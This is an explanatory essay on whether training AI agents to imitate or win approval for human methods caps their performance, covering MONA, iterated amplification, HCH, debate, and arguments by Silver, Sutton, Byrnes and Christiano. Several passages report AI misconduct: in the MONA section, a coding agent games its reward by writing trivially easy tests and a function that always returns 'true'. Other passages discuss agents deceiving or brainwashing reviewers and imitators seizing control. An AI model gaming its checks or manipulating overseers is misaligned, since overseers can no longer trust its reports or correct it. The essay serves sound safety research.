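# Imitating Human Methods and the Ceiling It Sets on AI Performance

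## What it means to reward an agent for human methods

An AI agent is a program that acts in a series of steps, each of which changes the situation for the next. A robot arm stacking boxes is an agent, and so is a coding assistant that edits files and runs them. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts so as to score higher in future. Whoever designs the reward can base it on the result the agent reaches, the steps it takes, or both. In the extreme case, the reward depends on whether each step is the one a person would have taken. An agent trained this way stays close to methods people already use. Researchers disagree about whether this also puts a ceiling on its performance, meaning a level that no amount of further data or computing power would lift it past.

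### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a coding agent. In one small task, the user wants a function that takes the three side lengths of a triangle and returns "true" if at least two of them are equal. The agent first writes some tests (example triangles with their correct answers) and then writes the function. It chooses each action according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. Training changes this policy.

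With an outcome reward, the developers run the finished function on hidden tests and reward the agent for the share the function passes. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the code, so the agent can use outcome search, trying thousands of odd programs and keeping whatever scores well.

Approval differs from outcome reward because the overseer gives it before seeing the real consequences. The overseer, here a programmer who may have AI tools to help, reads each proposed step and rewards it if they judge it to be a good one. A reviewer who first runs the program and then marks it down for crashing is giving an outcome reward.

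Behavior cloning needs no reward. The developers record what skilled programmers did and train the policy to predict it. For each recorded situation, they adjust the policy's parameters so that it gives slightly more probability to the action the person took. Language models are first trained in much the same way, by predicting the next word of human text, and Farquhar and colleagues count that stage as a kind of imitation learning.

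The results also depend on the optimization horizon, which is how far ahead training counts rewards when it adjusts a step. With a horizon of one step, only the reward for that step counts, so when the coding agent writes its tests, it gets no credit for anything that happens when it writes the function. With a longer horizon, it can learn to write tests that make the function easier to write.

### Why anyone would reward the method

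The standard advice is to reward the outcome and leave the method to the agent. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, write that reward is for telling a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Their example is chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game, so the reward should come only from winning. Designers can still use what they know about method elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

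This is good advice when the designer can define winning exactly. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Nobody had to understand it to trust the reward behind it, because the rules of Go define victory exactly. Most work has no such rules, so a score for a piece of software or a year of business decisions only approximates what people want. An agent that searches hard enough may find ways to raise the score without doing what people want.

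Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the test-writing agent for writing valid and correct tests, and then for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which counted the rewards for both steps together, the agent learned to write correct tests that were far too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. In the triangle task, for example, it could write ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, and then a function that always returns "true". Each of those tests is correct, and the trouble lies in the plan that connects them to the code, so a reviewer looking only at the tests could easily miss it.

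Developers can patch a trick like this once they notice it. Farquhar and colleagues worry about later systems whose tricks nobody notices. They propose combining a short optimization horizon with approval, so that any foresight in the agent's behavior comes from an overseer who understood why the step would help. They acknowledge that the agent will also miss "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good", and they do not recommend the method for current systems. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organization Ought, gives a more everyday reason to reward methods, which is that long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research often have no outcome available to reward.

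### From outcome reward to imitation

Few proposals sit at either extreme. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought imagines an AI adviser for a business. Its developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools. Or they could combine the two, training it to imitate human choices but using an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look about equally good.

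Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much the actual outcome leaks into it. They expect more leakage to bring higher measured reward and less safety. With imitation added at the far end, the scale looks like this for the coding agent:

| What the reward depends on | In the triangle task |
|---|---|
| The result alone | The function passes hidden tests, however odd the code |
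| A simulated result | The reviewer watches the agent finish the job in a simulator and scores the step by how that went |
| The forecast of a stronger judge | A research team or a prediction market expects the step to help |
| The overseer's view that the step is sensible | The reviewer sees why the step helps, though someone else might have to finish the job |
| The overseer's own plan | The reviewer could finish the job from here and thinks the step brings that closer |
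| A match with the overseer's own step | The agent writes the line the reviewer would have written |

The middle of this scale goes back to *Approval directed agents* (2014) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which describes a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur therefore picks the step Hugh would rate highly now, rather than trying to bring about a future state Hugh would like.

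An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. When playing chess, Arthur would make moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano answers that this Hugh is largely hypothetical and can be much more capable than the real Hugh. He can have assistants and powerful computers, and he can spend hours on a decision that takes Arthur a fraction of a second. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should examine next, and let the final move follow from them.

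Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to the step he thinks best and 0 to everything else, and Arthur can predict his choice perfectly. Christiano notes that Arthur then does what Hugh instructs. This case, the bottom row of the table, amounts to imitation because Arthur can earn reward only by agreeing with Hugh. The row above it leaves some room for improvement, since a reviewer may approve a step that fits their plan better than the step they had in mind.

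An agent can be rewarded for matching a randomly chosen person or trained to reproduce how often people take each action, and the difference affects the ceiling on its performance. Suppose programmers given the triangle task write a correct comparison 70 percent of the time and make each of three different mistakes 10 percent of the time. An agent rewarded for matching a randomly chosen programmer does best by writing the correct line every time, because any other choice matches less often. Behavior cloning's usual training objective is lowest when the policy reproduces the recorded frequencies, so a perfect clone writes the correct line only 70 percent of the time and makes each mistake as often as people do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general form of this in *Transcendence*. In their setting, where every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the example for any situation,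 a model that copies the whole spread of actions never outperforms the best demonstrator, while a model that always takes the most likely action sometimes can. Always taking the most likely action helps only if that action is a good one, since an agent rewarded for matching would make the same mistake every time if 60 percent of the programmers made it.

Rewarding imitation can favor failure when the agent cannot do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Its slow stacking never matches the person's behavior, whereas failing every time would match it in 5 percent of trials. By several natural measures of similarity, the best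 imitator is therefore a robot that always fails, even though everyone wants slow success, which the person never demonstrated. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, gives the limiting case, in which the teacher can only walk and the learner can only crawl, so the learner can never move in a way that passes for the teacher's.

### The safety appeal

A copycat is attractive because, in Christiano's phrase, it "never does anything you wouldn't do". An agent that copies its user will not plot to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place. But Christiano argues that no real system comes with this guarantee, because what an imperfect copy does depends on how it falls short, as the block-stacking robot illustrates.

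Cohen and Hutter are more confident in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation, and training pushes an advanced imitator away from those. They then answer six counterarguments, most of which imagine that some goal-seeking part inside the imitator takes control of its behavior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) gives the intuition some mathematical support by bounding how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. The argument seems strongest for agents with roughly human powers, since there is no record of what people do with vastly greater ones.

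Most language models get only part of this protection. According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the leading models start from a purely predictive policy, then undergo reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from it. The paper argues that this penalty can fail.

### Three ways of exceeding people

An agent that copies a person exactly can still outperform that person. A coding agent that writes exactly what its teacher would write, but finishes in seconds and runs as a thousand copies at once, gets far more done than the teacher, even though its code is no better. Christiano remarks that in many cases this is the whole point of automation.

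An agent can also make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only about a fifth of the facts right. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The experts' errors were scattered at random, so the truth was the most common answer even though most answers were wrong. Real people share misconceptions, which can make a wrong answer the most common one. A model then does better to follow people who know the subject, which is possible if, for example, lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that no single expert could answer, because one knows the first fact in a chain and another knows the second. A model that combines the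 two facts does something new, even though it learned each fact from an expert.

The remaining way to exceed people is to use methods nobody has used. Move 37 is the usual example, and Farquhar and colleagues think their approval-based training would struggle to produce it. A report that a system beats every human expert does not by itself show whether the system was faster, was steadier, or found something new.

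New methods also differ in whether an overseer can recognize or check their steps. A step is recognizable if a competent person would understand it and could have taken it. A step is checkable if a person or a machine can verify that it is correct, even if no person would have thought of it. In the triangle example, most programmers would compare the sides pair by pair. An agent might instead multiply the three differences between the sides and test whether the product is zero. A reviewer who would never have written this can still confirm that it works, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero. A more extreme case is a computer-checked proof, where a program can verify thousands of steps that no mathematician would have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a milder version of this gap between checking a step and thinking of it when they observe that plans are easier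 to evaluate than to make.

An overseer who approves any plan they can check therefore gives an agent more freedom than one who approves only what they would have done themselves. This still rules out plans the overseer cannot assess at all. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines an AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology whose proposals use concepts its supervisor has never heard of.

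Sutton and David Silver, both reinforcement-learning researchers, are among those who believe there is a ceiling. They argue that performance far beyond the human level requires open-ended search over outcomes, because people cannot demonstrate or endorse methods they have not discovered. Christiano and others argue that a model can perform well beyond any person by combining a great many steps, each small enough for a person to follow. In their approach, the overseer gets help from copies of the model, and the process is repeated.

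## The argument that copying people sets a ceiling

The case for a ceiling comes down to three premises:

1. An agent trained to match or please a person earns nothing for a step that the person would neither take nor approve in advance.
2. In many tasks, the best methods include steps of that kind.
3. Nothing else in the agent's training or use makes up for losing them.

If all three premises are true, an agent limited to human methods levels off below one that searches over outcomes, however much data and computing power both receive. The first premise is true almost by definition when the agent is rewarded for imitation. It is less certain when the agent is rewarded for approval, because people often approve of ideas they would never have had. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

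### Judging a step before seeing its result

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), make the best-known case for the first premise. They object to rewarding an agent for an expert's approval, which they call human prejudgement. They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance" because the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, based on the measured effects of the agent's actions. A health assistant's rewards would depend on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and those of a program that designs materials would depend on tensile strength.

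A grounded reward can still come from a person. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, while a pastry chef who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be tasty is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton therefore object to imitation and to approval given before the result is known, but not to human judgment as such.

The argument depends heavily on the word "usually". An expert undervalues a good step only if they cannot see why it is good, even with an explanation and time to check. A programmer who sees the product of the three differences between a triangle's sides needs one line of algebra to approve the trick, so judging it before seeing its results does no harm. Judging in advance is a serious problem when a step's merit shows only in its consequences, as with a drug whose effect no chemist can work out from the molecule. The first premise, as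 applied to approval, is therefore a matter of degree, and better tools for checking would weaken it.

Someone must also choose what grounded rewards measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and that a neural network could turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's later satisfaction would be used to correct the network. This works well when the user can judge the results within weeks. For a ten-year research program, the designers must either wait for the results or prejudge them by picking an interim measure that looks promising. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to correct many bad rewards, but they say this isn't guaranteed. They also acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

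Their paper separately claims that good human data is running out. That shortage is a different problem from a ceiling, which would remain even if the supply of data were unlimited.

### Old answers and old methods

Silver and Sutton support the second premise with a thought experiment. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, one trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage through contact with the world, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that only imitated them would have had no such contact.

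This argument is persuasive about answers but less so about methods, because people made each of those advances themselves, using human methods such as hypotheses and experiments. An agent that copied what investigators did, including their laboratory work, might not have been limited to what they already believed. The ceiling on imitation therefore depends partly on whether the agent copies people's written conclusions or the process by which they reached new ones.

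Silver and Sutton do give an example in which the method also seems to have changed. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof-checking program to test them, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say it proves theorems quite differently from how a mathematician does. But it started from human proofs, which suggests that imitation and outcome search can be stages of the same training.

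The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025), has made this reply. Silver often compares human data to a fossil fuel, and in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) he calls systems that learn for themselves "a renewable fuel". Patel accepts the comparison but points out that civilization needed fossil fuels to get to where it is, even though they run out. Similarly, a model that has imitated people could be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. If so, the ceiling applies only to agents that learn by imitation alone. Silver and Sutton's wording allows for this, since they say that imitation "in isolation" is unlikely to reach superhuman intelligence across many important tasks.

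Both men have since founded companies based on their view. Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. In April it raised $1.1 billion to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton started Oak Lab in July with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world for as long as it acts. These companies may eventually supply good evidence about the ceiling, but probably not soon. FutureSearch's *How Long Will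 David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a median forecast of early 2028 for Ineffable's first public result, most likely from games or simulated environments.

### An approver inside the agent's planning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches the first premise differently, starting from the reason for using approval at all. An agent that tries to obtain good reviews may learn to deceive or manipulate the reviewer. One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by the reviewer's present standards before acting on it. The agent would then drop a plan to brainwash the reviewer, because the reviewer as they are today would be appalled by it, even though they would be delighted with it once brainwashed.

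This remedy needs the reviewer's judgment whenever the agent compares plans. Byrnes notes that a person ordinarily considers several plans a second, so a useful amount of AI work might involve billions or trillions of evaluations. Nobody could hire people to make that many, so the agent would have to consult a learned model of the reviewer as it thinks, and the reviewer's ignorance would then limit its thinking. A human reviewer can wait to see whether a new piece of nanotechnology works, but the learned model has to rate half-formed ideas that involve concepts the reviewer has never encountered, without any basis for judging them.

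Christiano would answer that the agent should predict what the reviewer would conclude after long study with help from capable assistants. Byrnes thinks the methods proposed for building such a reviewer would not work very well.

Byrnes does see a way for approval to guide an agent without limiting it so tightly. His example is human pride. A string theorist may refuse to fake a result because someone they admire would despise them for it. That person may be long dead or a cartoon character, and need not know any physics. Their imagined approval rules out dishonest conduct without limiting how good the theorist's physics can be. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Approval alone would also not be enough to train an agent in physics, because approval that covers only honesty and similar virtues doesn't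 teach the subject, so some other reward would have to.

### Copying a learner without copying the learning

Byrnes's second argument, also published in March 2026, concerns the third premise. People get better at things, but he thinks that in practice an agent that copies people would not copy this.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts out playing at random and improves over a million rounds of practice. After each round, its learning algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it plays. Suppose developers then train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves over that whole history. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as the program it imitates, but not to keep improving over the next ten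 million moves and find strategies that weren't in its training data, as the original program might with more practice. To do that, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stayed fixed, using only the temporary values it computes as it runs.

Byrnes makes the same claim about people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or, if its training data covers category theory, a branch of mathematics, Joe after a month of studying it. But Byrnes argues that the model cannot imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its data. A hundred human geniuses sealed in a building for a century would come out with new sciences, while a hundred frozen imitations of them would not.

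Byrnes grants that this limit applies only to practical imitators, not to imitation in principle. An ideal imitator could search every possible computer program for an explanation of what it saw. It would eventually find the learning algorithm itself, which it could then run. No real computer could do that search, and a transformer covers a much narrower range of explanations.

The first reply in the discussion under his post is that a language model can record new ideas in its context (the text it can read while working) and build on them later. In response, Byrnes proposes a test that involves removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, then putting linear-algebra textbooks in its context and asking it to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail, because each idea in the books makes sense only to someone who has absorbed the earlier ones. A transformer processes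 its text through a fixed number of layers for each new word, and he thinks those layers are too few to build the whole subject up from nothing. By the same reasoning, the model could not follow any notes it wrote.

Byrnes's critics reply that notes can be much better than textbooks. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, try several versions, and notice when one hasn't helped. A good enough note might express a hard idea in a form that the model's early layers can process at once, leaving the remaining layers to build on it. Nobody had run the linear-algebra test when Byrnes proposed it. He also wrote before the AI-written proofs of famous open problems in 2026, though those would not settle the dispute if the models behind them were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

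The other main reply is based on reinforcement learning. Developers train language models with it as well as by imitation, and the longer the training tasks, the more a model gains by learning something early in a task and using it later. Developers can also add a model's successful work to its successor's training data, so that a series of models learns even though each one is frozen. Byrnes doesn't deny that some such system could keep learning, but he says the learning would come from the procedure that changes the weights, not from imitation. This answer preserves his claim but limits it to agents trained only by imitation, which hardly anyone now builds.

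Some readers thought Byrnes had blamed imitation for what was really a weakness of transformers. One of them ran a small test with a different kind of network, which carries memory from step to step. The network learned to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It saw only 50 steps at a time in training, but it kept learning about the machines up to the hundredth step. This shows that a frozen network can copy a learning process and run it for more steps than it saw in training, at least when the process is far simpler than inventing a science.

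Another reader cited published work in which an imitator seemed to surpass the learning program it was trained to copy. Byrnes replied that the imitator's data probably also included later stages of the program's training, when the program had become good, and the reader conceded the point. The exchange produced a clear experiment, which is to stop recording the program well before it finishes improving and see whether the imitator improves beyond the last recorded performance.

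If Byrnes is right, the ceiling may still be high. He thinks a language model can do a full day's skilled programming without learning anything new, because it has read more code than a person could read in a lifetime and can recombine what it knows. In his view, it cannot form new concepts and build on them. One of his critics suggests that much AI research needs few new concepts and might fall below such a ceiling.

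### Falling below the human level

An imitator can perform worse than the person it copies. *Against mimicry* gives an example simple enough to calculate, in which a robot imitates a person stacking blocks. The person succeeds quickly in 95 percent of trials and fails in the rest, while the robot can only succeed slowly or fail.

One of Christiano's measures of similarity is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let R(x) be the probability that the robot shows behavior x, and H(x) the probability that the person does. The divergence of the robot from the person is

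D(R‖H) = Σ R(x) ln [R(x) / H(x)]

where the sum runs over everything the robot might do. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the two behave identically, and it rises as the robot does things that are rare for the person.

A robot that always fails has R = 1 for failure, where the person has H = 0.05, so its divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats. The person never stacks slowly, so H = 0 for that outcome. If the robot stacks slowly, whether always or only occasionally, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Always failing is therefore the only policy available to the robot that has a finite divergence.

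A few slow demonstrations would not help much. If the person stacked the blocks slowly in 0.1 percent of trials and still failed in 5 percent, the robot's best imitation would keep the same 1-to-50 ratio between the two behaviors, stacking slowly in about 2 percent of its trials and failing in the other 98 percent.

Behavior cloning usually minimizes the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the person's behavior instead of the robot's. Because the robot never stacks quickly, this divergence is infinite for every policy open to it and cannot rank them. If the robot could stack quickly by luck in 1 percent of trials, the divergence could rank policies but would again favor failure. It would be about 4.2 nats if the robot failed in the other 99 percent of trials, compared with about 4.3 if it failed in 5 percent and stacked slowly in 94 percent.

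An imitator can incur a larger penalty for brilliance than for incompetence. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, reports that AlphaGo's engineers put the odds of a person choosing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. By the first formula, an agent certain to play it in that position would be 9.2 nats from human players, about three times the distance between the robot that always drops the blocks and its teacher.

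The trouble arises because the robot cannot do what the person does. Language models can have the same problem, even though they can type anything a person can. An expert may write in one line an answer that a model could reach only through pages of working, and the expert's text doesn't contain those pages. A wrong answer stated confidently in one line then looks more like the expert's writing than a long, correct derivation does.

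Christiano sees no easy and principled way to repair imitation itself. His most obvious remedy is to go back to maximizing something. The agent could work out what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could maximize a rater's score for how well each action carries out the intended behavior. A rater would score slow stacking well, so replacing even a little of the strict matching with approval removes the absurdity. He also suggests having a person give demonstrations by directing an AI that already handles the basic motions. The learner would then copy the pair, which is more capable than the person alone.

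### Faster copies and harder predictions

The simplest reply to the third premise is that copies are fast and cheap. This refutes the premise for tasks that need only more work of the same quality, but not for tasks where every copy would get stuck at the same place. Byrnes's sealed building is meant to be such a case, because a thousand frozen copies begin each day with only the knowledge they had on the first.

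Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues in a written exchange with Christiano that imitating someone exactly is harder than surpassing their skill. Building a program that could beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. The second program would need to reproduce his tastes, habits and characteristic mistakes as well as his strength. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper.

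Yudkowsky has made the related point that predicting text, as language models are trained to do, can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, which can be extremely hard. So the ability needed to predict text isn't limited to that of the people who wrote it, and a model trained on this task for long enough could develop abilities that none of them had.

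A model that imitates people will not necessarily act any better than they did. A perfect imitator of Shusaku may have to understand Go more deeply than he did to foresee his mistakes, but it still makes those mistakes when it plays. Getting stronger play from it requires a goal other than imitation, for instance by rewarding wins or having a judge approve good moves. Yudkowsky's point therefore supports Patel's view that imitation is a good starting point. It also suggests that imitation is an inefficient way to reach the human level, since a developer who wanted strong Go could get it more easily by other means. Christiano agreed in the exchange that his own plans could not rely on perfect imitation.

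We can tell by argument alone that an exact, frozen copy of one person, working alone and at that person's pace, will choose no better than the person would. But nobody proposes to build only such a copy. Christiano would give the person AI assistants, and most developers add reinforcement learning. How much either helps depends on facts about tasks and machines that the argument's premises don't cover, such as how often a hard problem can be broken into parts that a person could follow.

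## The argument that many human-sized steps can exceed human ability

If an agent can be only as good as the overseer it learns from, developers can improve it by giving it a better overseer. Paul Christiano proposes an overseer made up of a person and copies of the agent. The person can hand parts of a problem to the copies, and together they may answer questions the person couldn't answer alone. Developers would train the agent to match what the group achieves, which would make it a better assistant, and then repeat the process. Christiano calls this iterated amplification. Each piece of work stays small enough for a person to do, but the agent might end up far more capable than any person.

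Under this argument, an agent trained on approval still gets no reward for steps its overseer would reject. In comments printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a reader's guide to the proposal, Christiano says that approval might be too limiting if developers used it alone. He thinks relying on approval has no drawback as long as the agent doesn't need to be as capable as its overseer. This is always the case in iterated amplification, because the overseer is a person helped by several copies of the agent.

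### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert, H, and a model, X, that is learning to answer questions. H answers a question by asking copies of X subquestions and using their replies to decide on an answer.

In one of Christiano's examples, X doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. H asks a copy of X how people measure solubility, and it replies that they see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. H then asks about each substance and learns that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. H concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. X already had every fact that H used but hadn't put them together.

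Getting a better answer in this way is called amplification. The developers then train X to give H's final answer to the original question without subquestions, which is called distillation. The next time solubility comes up, H can treat it as one small part of a harder question.

Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, stands in for H most of the time. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the developers record every subquestion and answer.
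2. The developers train H′ to predict the decisions H made in those records.
3. H′ answers many more questions, again with copies of X to help.
4. The developers train X to predict these answers from the questions alone.

At first X replies at random, so H can answer only what a person could answer unaided. X learns those simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones that X can answer, X learns the new answers, and so on. X is still imitating, as in behavior cloning, but the demonstrations improve as X improves.

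In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compares iterated amplification to a Go program that learned to predict the moves chosen by a slower search, which itself relied on the program's predictions. But the rules of Go determine who won. OpenAI explains that the game-playing method reinforces a training signal that already exists, whereas iterated amplification has to build one up. Only H's choices about what to ask and how to combine the replies define a good answer, so if H consistently weighs something wrongly, there is no final score to reveal the error.

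### Comparing two transit systems

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained to imitate planners would repeat their misjudgments. Training a model on how transit systems turn out would be very slow, because each new example arrives ten years late. With iterated amplification, H could divide the question roughly like this:

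- Which design would be more useful?
  - Which routes and groups of riders would each serve well or badly?
  - How many people would ride it, given present use, errors in the counts, and trends?
  - How fast would it be, and how often would it break down?
- Which would cost more?
  - What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ?
  - How much disruption would construction cause?
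  - How should the city trade costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

If training covers the small questions first, X can answer the larger ones directly by the time H has to choose between the designs. Some of the questions require value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these judgments from H along with the facts.

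A planner with a week might study a few of these matters closely. H and the copies can study all of them, and hundreds of smaller ones, so their more thorough answer could be better than any planner's judgment, even though a planner could have done each part. Silver and Sutton would still call the answer prejudgement, since nobody has built either system. If the number of riders depends on something no planner has noticed, dividing the question will expose it only if one of the copies studies the records of past systems closely enough to find it.

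### When small gains add up

The method depends on H being able to coordinate several copies of X so that they do better than one copy. Any improvement is enough. If ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, their answers are still worth learning from, even though this would be an inefficient way to organize human workers. Christiano and colleagues think coordinating copies is easier than managing people, because copies can work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts, and H doesn't have to deal with office politics. The paper's main evidence that the assumption holds for real tasks is that human organizations often outperform individuals despite these problems.

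Distillation usually loses some of what amplification gained, because X imitates the larger system imperfectly. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* states that each round must gain more than it loses for progress to occur. Suppose amplification improves performance by 10 percent and distillation then loses 4 percent. Performance rises by 5.6 percent a round and almost triples in 20 rounds. If distillation instead loses 10 percent, performance falls by 1 percent a round.

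The gains can also shrink with each round. If the first round adds 10 percent, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, performance never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, even if distillation loses nothing. Each round still satisfies the assumption that several copies beat one. For the agent to go far beyond people, several copies must keep beating one by a worthwhile margin even when each copy is already very good.

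Errors can build up as well. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic puzzles and a program in place of H. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was at the depth below, because it needed several correct subanswers to get one answer right. Suppose each answer needs three correct subanswers, and X answers the simplest questions correctly 99 percent of the time. Five levels up, an answer depends on 243 simple ones. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all 243 are correct only about 9 percent of the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy, that rises to about 78 percent. H can reduce these errors by asking for the same fact in several ways and comparing the replies, provided the copies don't all make the same mistake.

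Christiano has also described a case in which amplification must stop. Imagine a person whose brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn the rule's value for a string is to read it to the person, one digit per second, and hear the response. If everyone works in sessions of N seconds, no number of sessions will reveal the value for a string of N + 1 digits, though a slightly longer session would. This limit is harmless if the rule is noise, but Christiano grants that it may be a real problem if the rule holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. Some expertise may be partly like this. For example, a doctor who has followed a patient for ten years may have a sound impression of them that a series of doctors, each working for one day, could not assemble from notes.

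### A person consulting copies of the same person

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano describes the ideal limit of the process, which he calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Evan Hubinger notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that training would reach this limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH therefore indicates the most that the imitative form of the method could achieve.

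If every copy of Hugh passes his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. One reader of Christiano's post explained that Hugh can avoid this by answering any question he can and splitting the others into smaller ones. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three lemmas, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas, and this continues until someone can write down a proof. Another reader objected that the result is only what Hugh would have found by himself, given enough time. This seems right, but it could take him millions of years.

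HCH can also have more than one solution. Suppose there were an answer so persuasive that anyone who read it would repeat it in reply to every question. If all the copies gave this answer, each would be correctly predicting what Hugh would say after consulting the others. Christiano replied that when the chain of questions has no guaranteed end, the definition does not single out one system, and designers would need to rule out the bad ones.

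### What complexity theory suggests

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

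*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to compare ways of training an AI. It treats the person as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes the AI has unlimited computing power, so that only the person's supervision can limit it. Its main proposal is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which one won.

| The person's part in training | Problems the AI can learn to solve |
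|---|---|
| Supplies answers for it to imitate | P |
| Judges answers that it finds | NP |
| Judges a debate with polynomially many turns | PSPACE |
| Combines answers from copies, through polynomially many levels | PSPACE |

The first two rows restate the difference between imitating a step and checking it. The last row is iterated amplification, which can solve problems too large for one person. For example, suppose H has to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. H asks one copy to count those in the lower half of the range and another to count those in the upper half, then adds the results. Each copy does the same with its own half. After 100 levels, every range contains a single number, and a copy only has to test whether it is prime. No copy does anything harder than that test or an addition, but together they check more than 10³⁰ numbers. Debate needs much less human work on the same problem.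 One debater states the count for the whole range and for each half, and the other points to a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one number is left, which the judge tests.

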